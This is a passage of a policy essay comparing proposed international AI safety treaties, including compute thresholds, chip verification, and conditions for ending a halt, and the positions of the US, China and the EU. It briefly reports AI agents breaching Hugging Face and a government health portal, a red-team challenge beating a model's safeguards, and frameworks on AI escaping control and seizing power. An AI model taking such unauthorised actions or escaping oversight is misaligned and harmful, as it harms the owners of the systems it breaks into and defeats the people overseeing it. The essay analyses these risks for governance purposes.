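Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, come closest to putting a tolerable level of risk into treaty language. Their outline, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, is for a framework convention, the form of treaty that Singapore's foreign minister suggested in September 2026. A follow-up agreement, or protocol, would cover AI safety. Under it, no state could let anyone within its jurisdiction build or run AI that "poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety". The protocol sorts systems into four tiers:

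| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safeguards reduce the risk |

A council would set the boundaries between tiers, and a scientific commission would estimate the risk of each type of system. The outline gives no figures for the boundaries and only suggests looking at targets from other industries, such as the one for core damage in nuclear reactors. Negotiators would need three numbers. Companies would care most about the boundary between "manageable" and "tolerable", because they could not build systems above it themselves.

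The ban on unacceptable risk also has an exception for states "authorized to do so by the international community". In the British scheme, a regulator must refuse an intolerable risk, so by that standard it is contradictory to authorise an unacceptable one. The exception may be a drafting error, but a government that wanted to build a dangerous system would cite it.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* would have experts at national AI safety institutes decide when AI had come "too close to loss of control". Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would then "halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders". The same organization's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a broader trigger, under which the institutes would act when the risks of AI, including loss of control, "have become unacceptable".

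The full proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), adds a compute threshold. Training above it would trigger audits and oversight, and the institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. But the institutes would then have to decide how much risk is tolerable as well as estimate it, and the UN panel's mandate rightly keeps scientists out of that decision. The treaty would also need a rule for when the American institute wants to continue and the Chinese one wants to stop.

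*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the only one of these proposals with a full set of articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has similar wording and comes with a warning that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

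The MIRI researchers argue that a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, but that figure appears nowhere in their articles, and neither does any lower one. The articles instead set three limits on training, measured in operations (the individual calculations that chips perform):

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
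- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 operations needs approval first.

The draft treats unauthorised training above these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so no one has to prove what the developer intended. A technical body can also pause an approved training run if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but the articles do not define "worrisome".

| | Trigger | Who decides | Duty | Verification |
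|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI outline | Risk in the "unacceptable" tier | A council sets the tiers and a commission estimates the risk | Do not develop the system | An international agency monitors states and companies |
| Conditional treaty | Risk that has become "unacceptable" | AI safety institutes | Halt potentially unsafe training | Audits, and states checking one another |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 operations, or "worrisome" signs in a smaller run | A US-Chinese council and a technical body | Do not start the run, or pause it | Chip registers, inspectors and intelligence agencies |

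### Whose caution counts in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China control of its Executive Council, though they could later admit others. Inspectors from both governments must approve any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it starts. Either government can refuse, so the more cautious one sets the tolerable level of risk for these runs.

Once training starts, the less cautious government can set the risk limit. The technical body may order a pause, but each member of the council can veto its decisions. The American government could therefore veto a pause in an American company's training run even if China considered the run too dangerous, and China could do the same for a Chinese company. The draft could be changed to let either government order a pause, as it already lets either one refuse approval.

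The same problem affects surprise inspections of suspected sites. These need the agreement of the whole council, so either government could block an inspection on its own territory. Its rival would still receive all the technical body's information and could use its own spies and satellites, but it could not force an inspection.

### Why drafts limit computation

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before its training. A developer can calculate the amount of computation in advance:

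operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

For example, Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that developers may use in training. Sixteen of these chips at half capacity would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, because

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 630,000 ≈ 10^22.

An inspector can check each number on the left by counting chips, reading their specifications and examining records of their use, but has no comparable way to measure a probability of catastrophe. Arms-control negotiators have relied on measurable quantities before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union set a limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests without having to agree on how much more dangerous a larger warhead would be.

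A compute threshold still involves a choice about risk. To derive one from a probability ceiling, negotiators would have to know how likely a model trained with a given amount of computation is to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows. The MIRI researchers chose 10^24 operations because they expected models below that limit to be safe with 2025 training methods, and they wanted a margin for better methods. They describe their numbers as guesses. The limit is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025. A state that signed would be accepting an unknown level of risk from models below the limit.

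The CIGI outline also relies on computation in practice. Its commission could use computation as a proxy for risk, and only the joint laboratory could train systems above the computation limit for licensed companies. Once negotiators set that limit, companies would plan around it and might pay little attention to the risk tiers behind it.

### How a fixed threshold loosens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After t years, a run of 10^24 operations would therefore produce a model that originally needed 10^24 × 3^t. If this rate continued:

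| Years after signing | A run of 10^24 operations would match an original run of | Threshold that would keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

A treaty that never changed its threshold would permit much more dangerous models after five years than it did when states signed it. Its monitoring rules would also become less effective. After slightly more than four years, 10^22 operations would be enough to train a model as capable as any the treaty originally allowed. Someone with 16 H100s could do this in about a week without approval, and the draft does not require anyone to monitor a cluster of that size.

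Progress can also come in jumps. The same study estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make a threshold obsolete before the technical body noticed.

The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as training. States would have to control or prohibit work on much more efficient training methods, on training across scattered computers and on better AI chips. Approved training runs could use only techniques from an official list. If these rules reduced the yearly gain in training efficiency from a factor of 3 to 1.5 (an invented figure), the hundredfold improvement would take more than 11 years instead of four. These rules are the most intrusive part of the draft, but without them a compute threshold would soon become ineffective.

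States could also lower the threshold as training methods improve. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could do this immediately, but unless both the United States and China approved the change, the old threshold would return after 30 days, even though the new training methods would still exist. Negotiators could instead write an automatic yearly cut into the treaty and require agreement to stop it. That would help for a while, but if efficiency kept improving, the treaty would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers. The MIRI researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

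### Counting chips and watching their use

AI chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to keep them in a registered centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any private individuals.

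Existing chips are harder to find. Satellites can see a very large data centre, and its electricity use can give it away, but 100 chips fit easily into an ordinary building. The draft's appendix compares how quickly clusters could reach the prohibited level with how quickly the authorities hope to register them:

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
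| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable leaves a gap for small clusters. A developer with 50 chips could complete a prohibited run in about 234 days, long before the two-year target for finding every cluster of that size. The articles give states only 120 days to find and register everything, which, judging by the appendix, is unrealistic for the smallest clusters. The researchers also think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That range is too wide for an American inspector to check China's declared total simply by comparing it with official sales.

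After finding the chips, inspectors would have to establish what the chips are being used for. Chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent large-scale training while allowing ordinary use. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use or rerun a declared task to see whether the result matches. Devices built into the chips might eventually report on their use remotely, but the MIRI researchers expect secure versions to take another two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

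Verifying the research ban would depend more on information from people. The MIRI researchers estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large secret project, but a few people working on a new training method with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

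These checks apply to new training, so people could continue to run existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had already trained above 10^24 operations by mid-2025. The researchers argued that this was acceptable because existing models did not then seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. They warned that if developers train a model that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, a treaty would have to control its use as well. The breaches of July 2026 make that problem more pressing. A limit on training alone would give less protection the longer states wait.

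### When states could end a halt

A compute threshold cannot show when AI has become safe enough to develop further, so states would need another test before raising it. The articles of MIRI's draft treaty contain no such test, and the treaty would last indefinitely. In their commentary, the researchers suggest that states might wait for years of success in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a carefully run global AI project.

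Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines what such a test could be. The paper assumes that NATO members and China have agreed on a limit on training computation, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. It grades each possible condition on how accurately it tracks the real risk, how easily states could verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and whether past treaties provide a precedent. Finke considers accuracy the most important of these. The table gives each condition's grades for accuracy and verifiability, and its main weakness.

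| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | The halt may continue after the risk has gone |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Developers can prepare to resume on the expiry date, whatever the risk |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | Low | States may dispute whether a withdrawal is legitimate |
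| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Safety under the halt is weak evidence of safety without it |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and the project must still decide what is safe |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has settled how to measure it |
| Conditions that states specify later | Not graded | Not graded | States must still agree on them |

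The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous. One database counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, so a strict version of this condition would fail every year, while a loose one would provide little information about extinction risk. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also deliberately cause an incident.

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with more powerful AI. Finke considers several technical tests for it. One would require a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, but many developers apparently consider this unachievable. Another would require researchers to explain a model's outputs completely in terms of concepts they understand, but they have not agreed on what counts as success.

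A more practical test would be to pay people to try to make a model produce harmful answers. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the private trial could have relaxed the halt for a system that outsiders could defeat within days. Finke does not think any of these tests would be enough on its own.

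### A council's estimate with and without the agreement

States could instead decide whether to end the agreement by asking a council of experts to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe, such as human extinction within 25 years, with and without the agreement. This is the only condition in Finke's survey that directly uses the probability of catastrophe. The rule as printed is backwards, because it would end the agreement if the likelihood were "substantially lower with the agreement in place", which is when the agreement is most useful. Finke presumably meant that states should end it when it no longer substantially reduces the likelihood.

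Even the corrected rule is different from a probability ceiling. In these invented cases, states end the halt if it reduces the 25-year risk of extinction by less than one percentage point:

| Case | Risk with the halt | Risk without it | Reduction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 5 points | Continue |
| B | 5% | 5.1% | 0.1 points | End |
| C | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.049 points | End |

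In case C, the halt ends because AI has become fairly safe. Without the halt, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 50,000, below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. In case B, the halt ends because it has stopped working, perhaps because countries outside the agreement are building the same systems. The yearly risk would be about 1 in 480, far above the ceiling. States might then do better to strengthen the agreement than to abandon it. They would need to ask the council both how much the halt reduces the risk and how much risk remains.

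The decision also depends on what "substantially" means. In case C, the halt removes 98% of the risk, so a state that judged the reduction as a percentage would continue the halt.

Finke worries most that states might disagree with the council. They might give more weight to mass unemployment than to rogue AI, or be more or less cautious than the experts, and could resent being bound by the council's answer. Nobody could check the estimate afterwards either, because only one future would happen, with the agreement or without it. Asking the council about particular safety problems would make its answers easier to check, but states would have to decide which problems matter before the council started work.

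### What happens if states cannot agree

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If states could not agree on them in time, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Finke models the proposal on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on binding cuts, but the AI restrictions would start immediately. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which include the main nuclear arms agreements, specifies how states would know that its purpose had been achieved, so negotiators would have little precedent to draw on.

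A state could also leave after "extraordinary events" with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke includes this option mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, and a departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other states could still attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

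The two plans would work differently in a deadlock. Suppose two governments both accept a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, but one estimates the risk of resuming development at 1 in 50,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000. Under Finke's plan, the halt would end after five years unless both agreed to extend it, so the less worried government would get its way. Under the MIRI draft, if these governments were the United States and China, the halt would continue until both agreed to lift it, so the more worried government would get its way.

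The MIRI rule is safer against irreversible harm once states have signed. But a government that fears being trapped in a permanent halt may refuse to sign, and Finke's time limit would make signing easier. Finke also suggests that states could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. No single government outside the group could then block the conditions for relaxing the halt, though states would have to bargain over who belongs to the group.

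## The positions of the United States, China and the European Union

The United States, China and the European Union have not accepted a maximum probability of AI catastrophe, either domestically or in an international agreement. The EU comes closest, because it expects developers to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable, but it lets each developer choose the standard. China wants the UN to lead on AI rules and insists that people must keep control of the technology. The United States rejects global control of AI but has begun to discuss incidents and military uses with China.

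### The United States

The Seoul statement was not binding, so Donald Trump's administration had nothing to withdraw from when it took office in January 2025 and changed course. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and complained of Chinese influence over technical standards. It also told officials to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with biological and nuclear weapons, so it accepted that the models could be dangerous even though it opposed international rules for them.

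In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. This objection concerns who makes the rules, so it might not rule out a limit that states agree on and each enforce at home. Trump went further at the General Assembly a year later, with a statement that, taken literally, rules out national limits too. After rejecting a "globalist scheme" of control, he added, "We will only encourage super intelligence", according to LBC's *China's AI warning to Trump*.

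Trump uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, China has agreed to use the term too. This could cause trouble in a treaty, because the MIRI researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that could destroy humanity. A ban meant to cover the few future systems that fit their definition would cover every chatbot under Trump's.

At home, the administration relies on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. The companies have since agreed on deadlines, which Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) describes:

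- By 31 December 2026 they are to set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls in areas such as cyber and biological security.
- By 31 January 2027 they are to set minimum standards for those controls. They will also try to hold meetings of independent board committees to review compliance.

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body, so they will have a large part in writing the standards they must meet.

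The deadlines cover controls but set no limit on the risk that remains. Suppose the companies agree that a filter must stop 99.9% of requests for help with a pathogen. About one request a year would get through if people made 1,000, and about 100 would if they made 100,000. The filter meets the standard in both cases, although the second is far more dangerous. Similarly, California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk but lets them decide how much is tolerable.

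Trump's remarks on limits have varied from week to week. Hours before he met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026)). Prosecutors usually act after harm is done, which is too late for a catastrophe. Two days later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead over China at a year or more and did not want to share the technology.

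He sounded more open to limits in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he again opposed "globalist regulation", but VOA also quotes him saying that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful". He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to Zhang (張) (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails" with China and told Fox News he would accept "reasonable" rules that did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).

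These remarks are less contradictory than they look. Trump has consistently refused a global authority and a slowdown, and by November he was willing to accept some limits if he settled them directly with Xi. But without definitions, nobody can tell whether he would accept a capability threshold, let alone a probability ceiling.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued within a divided administration for modest, voluntary guardrails. In May 2026 he said that the United States would write its own best practices and then "roll those out to the world". He also doubted that the two countries would be holding talks if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this view, the American lead makes talks possible. It also gives the United States a reason to resist a joint limit, because the leading country has the most to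 lose from one.

Some members of Congress want much more, including Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Trump's Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections and a new Congress meets in January, but one representative's demand is weak evidence of what it will do. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* says the Democrats' clearest signal on AI so far concerns tighter controls on chip exports.

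### China

In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which acknowledged that AI might one day escape human control, acquire resources, copy itself and try to take power from people. A second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and proposed grading risks by a system's level of intelligence, the setting in which it is used and the scale of its use. Regulators could develop these grades into capability thresholds, but the framework is guidance and sets no maximum probability of harm.

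China already uses numerical pass marks for chatbots, mainly to control unlawful, discriminatory and politically unwelcome content. In a technical document of February 2024, the same committee told companies to check at least 1,000 of a chatbot's answers before offering it to the public, and at least 90% had to be acceptable. The chatbot also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A 5% failure rate would be far too loose a limit on help with pandemic pathogens, but officials who already reject products for low scores would find a capability threshold familiar.

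China prefers to work through the UN on international AI governance. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which it presented in Shanghai in July 2025, supports the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It also calls for tests of AI risk, shared information about threats, emergency procedures and different rules for different levels of risk. A negotiated limit would need most of these, but the plan does not specify a tolerable level of risk.

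China has also proposed a Chinese-led body for cooperation on AI, which its premier, Li Qiang, announced at the Shanghai conference (TRT Global, *چین*). Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, while the United States was rejecting AI regulation through international bodies (Dawn). He called AI a "public good for the international community", and the organisation may be based in Shanghai (TechInformed). It would struggle to settle a dispute over differing American and Chinese risk estimates, because the American government would see it as belonging to one side.

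China's main stated objection is to unequal access. Li Qiang warned that monopolies, controls and barriers would confine AI to a few countries and companies, and he named the shortage of chips as a bottleneck. In July 2026 Xi told the same annual conference that AI must not create "new historical injustices" (Ma 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). A treaty that froze AI at its present level would preserve the American lead, so Chinese negotiators would probably want something in return for signing, such as chips or access to models.

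China did not endorse a unilateral slowdown when the heads of American AI companies called for one in September 2026. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who directs technology and cybersecurity research at a Chinese state think tank, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which louder calls to slow down make everyone go faster, because no country wants to stop alone. Li quotes the foreign minister, Wang Yi, who said that China gives equal weight to development and safety and wants to fit the brakes before setting off. Wang's metaphor implies that AI should have brakes but leaves open when anyone should use them.

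Li also suggests that China and the United States could warn each other of incidents and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. This is one scholar's proposal, but someone in Li's position is unlikely to publish an idea the government finds unacceptable.

Xi repeatedly stresses human control of AI. At the White House he named AI first among the two countries' priorities and said that they had the capability and responsibility to keep it "always under human control". An American official told the Los Angeles Times that his words reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. China's account of the talks adds that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump had claimed that morning that China, too, wanted to leave AI where it was. The Chinese account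 suggests that China wanted somewhat more, although it did not ask for a limit on development.

China's phrase "always under human control" commits it to very little for now, because Chinese officials have not defined control or said how anyone would prove it. Taken strictly, the phrase would set a red line that no developer could show it had respected.

China signed the Bletchley and Paris summit texts but not the Seoul plan or the two appeals of autumn 2026.

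### The European Union

Of the three, only the EU has a binding law written specifically for the most capable models. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses, including social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm, but few of these red lines concern catastrophes. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must test the models, assess and reduce the risk, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It does not define how low the risk must be, and it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

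The details are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies need not sign it, but those that do can use it to show that they obey the Act. A company that follows the code has to:

1. Identify the systemic risks of its model, always including four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
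2. Write its own criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable, and justify them.
3. For the four named risks, divide the risk into measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company may add estimates of risk.
4. Apply the criteria with a safety margin.
5. Continue only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or by restricting or withdrawing the model.

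The second step determines how strict the rest will be. If one company accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that its model causes a pandemic and another accepts 1 in a million, both could complete all five steps. The EU's AI Office could tell the first company that its justification was poor, but the code contains no figure to compare with the company's 1 in 1,000. Companies may also avoid stating a probability by defining their tiers only in terms of capability.

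This arrangement is reasonable in some respects. Estimates of the risk differ so widely that the Commission would have found it hard to justify one figure for every company, and a company that must defend its criteria in writing has at least made a decision that others can criticise. But when each company sets its own limit, the public doesn't get equal protection, and competition will tend to favour laxer criteria.

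Enforcement is much stronger than in the American accord. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it and, if necessary, order the company to withdraw it from the European market. These powers extend to American and Chinese companies that sell there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused, and no Chinese company appeared on the Commission's list of signatories that August. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that they do.

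If states agreed on a common capability threshold, the EU could apply it more easily than the United States or China, because it already has an office that receives companies' assessments and can act on them. The EU would have less power over a model that a company used only in its own laboratories outside the EU, or that a foreign military ran.

The EU has signed more statements on international limits than the United States or China. It joined the Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the 2025 Paris statement, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. The institution proposed in that call would need thresholds common to all companies, whereas EU rules still let companies choose their own.

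The EU also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, as did the United States under Joe Biden. The convention binds the states that ratify it and deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with these principles, but each party decides which uses are incompatible. The convention does not cover national defence. European governments have thus accepted treaty duties on AI, but not a common level of risk.

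### The dialogue and the incident channel

China and the United States have announced a dialogue on AI several times. Xi and Biden agreed to one in San Francisco in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to "launch" an intergovernmental dialogue (The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). They agreed to set one up again in Washington in September. The repeated announcements suggest the earlier talks had lapsed.

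The September agreement adds a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what the notifications would contain. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, thought the channel's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

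Officials would need a threshold for reporting to use the channel. Specialists interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen summit differed on where it might lie. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country might be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

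Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise American officials could not notify China about a breach that an American company had concealed from them.

A reporting threshold would be a much smaller commitment than a limit on risk, because it applies after an incident and doesn't require anyone to stop. But if the United States and China agreed on one, they would have jointly defined a level of harm from AI, which no joint declaration has done. The reports could also improve risk models, since each government would learn of incidents it could not observe itself. Other countries would gain less. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, but a channel between Washington and Beijing gives Australia no right to a warning.

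On 10 November Bessent described a wider agenda for the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a useful step towards a capability threshold, but agreeing on a test is harder than exchanging best practices, and Trump's reluctance to share American technology limits how much the evaluators could show each other.

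Six days after Bessent spoke, the American Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the two policies. He said that American laboratories must stay ahead because they are the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China opposed the new restrictions and threatened to retaliate. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

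### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he also put it more narrowly, saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

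The first version would cover an air-defence system that shoots down a single missile by itself. The others probably would not, because one interception would hardly count as a major operation. The difference matters to any army that wants machines to react faster than people can. Bessent did not say which version the presidents had accepted.

The Chinese account includes neither. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), gives the same summary. China's foreign ministry also described human control in general terms and mentioned no restrictions on military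 systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. This doesn't contradict Bessent, since a rule about military decisions would be one way to keep AI under human control, but China has not publicly confirmed the rule he described.

At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Nothing published since has made the two governments' understanding more definite. On 28 November neither government had yet explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

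An earlier agreement was narrower but better documented. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a statement, and the official Chinese summary echoed it, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. China had not made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

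| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | Use of nuclear weapons | Major military operations, and perhaps all military decisions involving AI |
| American source | White House statement | Bessent's interview |
| Chinese source | Official summary of the meeting | Only a general call for human control of AI |
| Published method of verification | None | None |

Bessent's narrower rule has the form of a red line because it forbids a use of AI without giving a probability. It is weak, however, because nobody has defined a "major" operation or said what a human must do to be "involved". The rule might require a human to confirm every strike, or it might let one officer approve a whole campaign and leave thousands of targets to a machine. With no joint text, either government could adopt the looser reading and claim to be keeping its word.

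Verification would be difficult even with good definitions. Software that requires an officer's approval can look almost identical to software that doesn't, and armies can change it quickly, whereas inspectors can count missiles. The Pentagon may also have conceded little, because its 2023 directive already required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 30 September 2026 the war secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Congress has not passed two bills introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI.

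The understanding falls far short of a ceiling on catastrophic risk because the probability of disaster can vary widely even when a human is involved. If an AI system wrongly recommended a major attack once every ten years and the officers reviewing its advice caught 99% of such errors, a mistaken attack would happen about once in 1,000 years. If the officers were rushed and caught only half, it would happen about once in 20 years. Both cases would comply with the understanding, though mistaken attacks would be 50 times as frequent in the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

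It also leaves out most of the dangers that a negotiated limit is meant to cover. It would not apply to a civilian model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen, or to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Its main value for a wider agreement is political. Trump rejects global control of AI, yet his treasury secretary presented a shared restriction on AI as one of the main achievements of the trip and said it had "nothing to do with competition". American officials would then find it harder to claim that every joint limit must weaken the country against China.

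### How the three positions compare

| | Limits accepted at home | Accepted with other states | Preferred venue | Stated objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary company controls and audits, with some state laws | Incident channel; human involvement in major military operations, according to Bessent | Direct talks with China | Global control would stifle AI and endanger the American lead |
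| China | Pass marks for chatbot content; non-binding guidance on loss of control | Incident channel; human control over nuclear use | The UN, alongside an organisation that China has proposed | Barriers and monopolies would exclude other countries |
| European Union | Bans on some uses; a compute threshold that triggers duties; risk criteria that companies choose | A call to explore an institution that would respond to capability thresholds | The UN and coordination between regulators | None to a common limit as such, but it has proposed no figure |

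The three have the most in common on serious incidents. European law requires companies to report them, and the United States and China have agreed to tell each other about them. A common definition of a serious incident would therefore require less of each government than a shared capability threshold, and the EU could offer its reporting rules as a starting point. The three are much further apart on where to negotiate. The United States will discuss AI with China but will not submit to a UN body. The EU is the only one of the three with legal power over frontier models, but it is not part of the talks between the two countries that build most of them.

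## The objection from sovereignty

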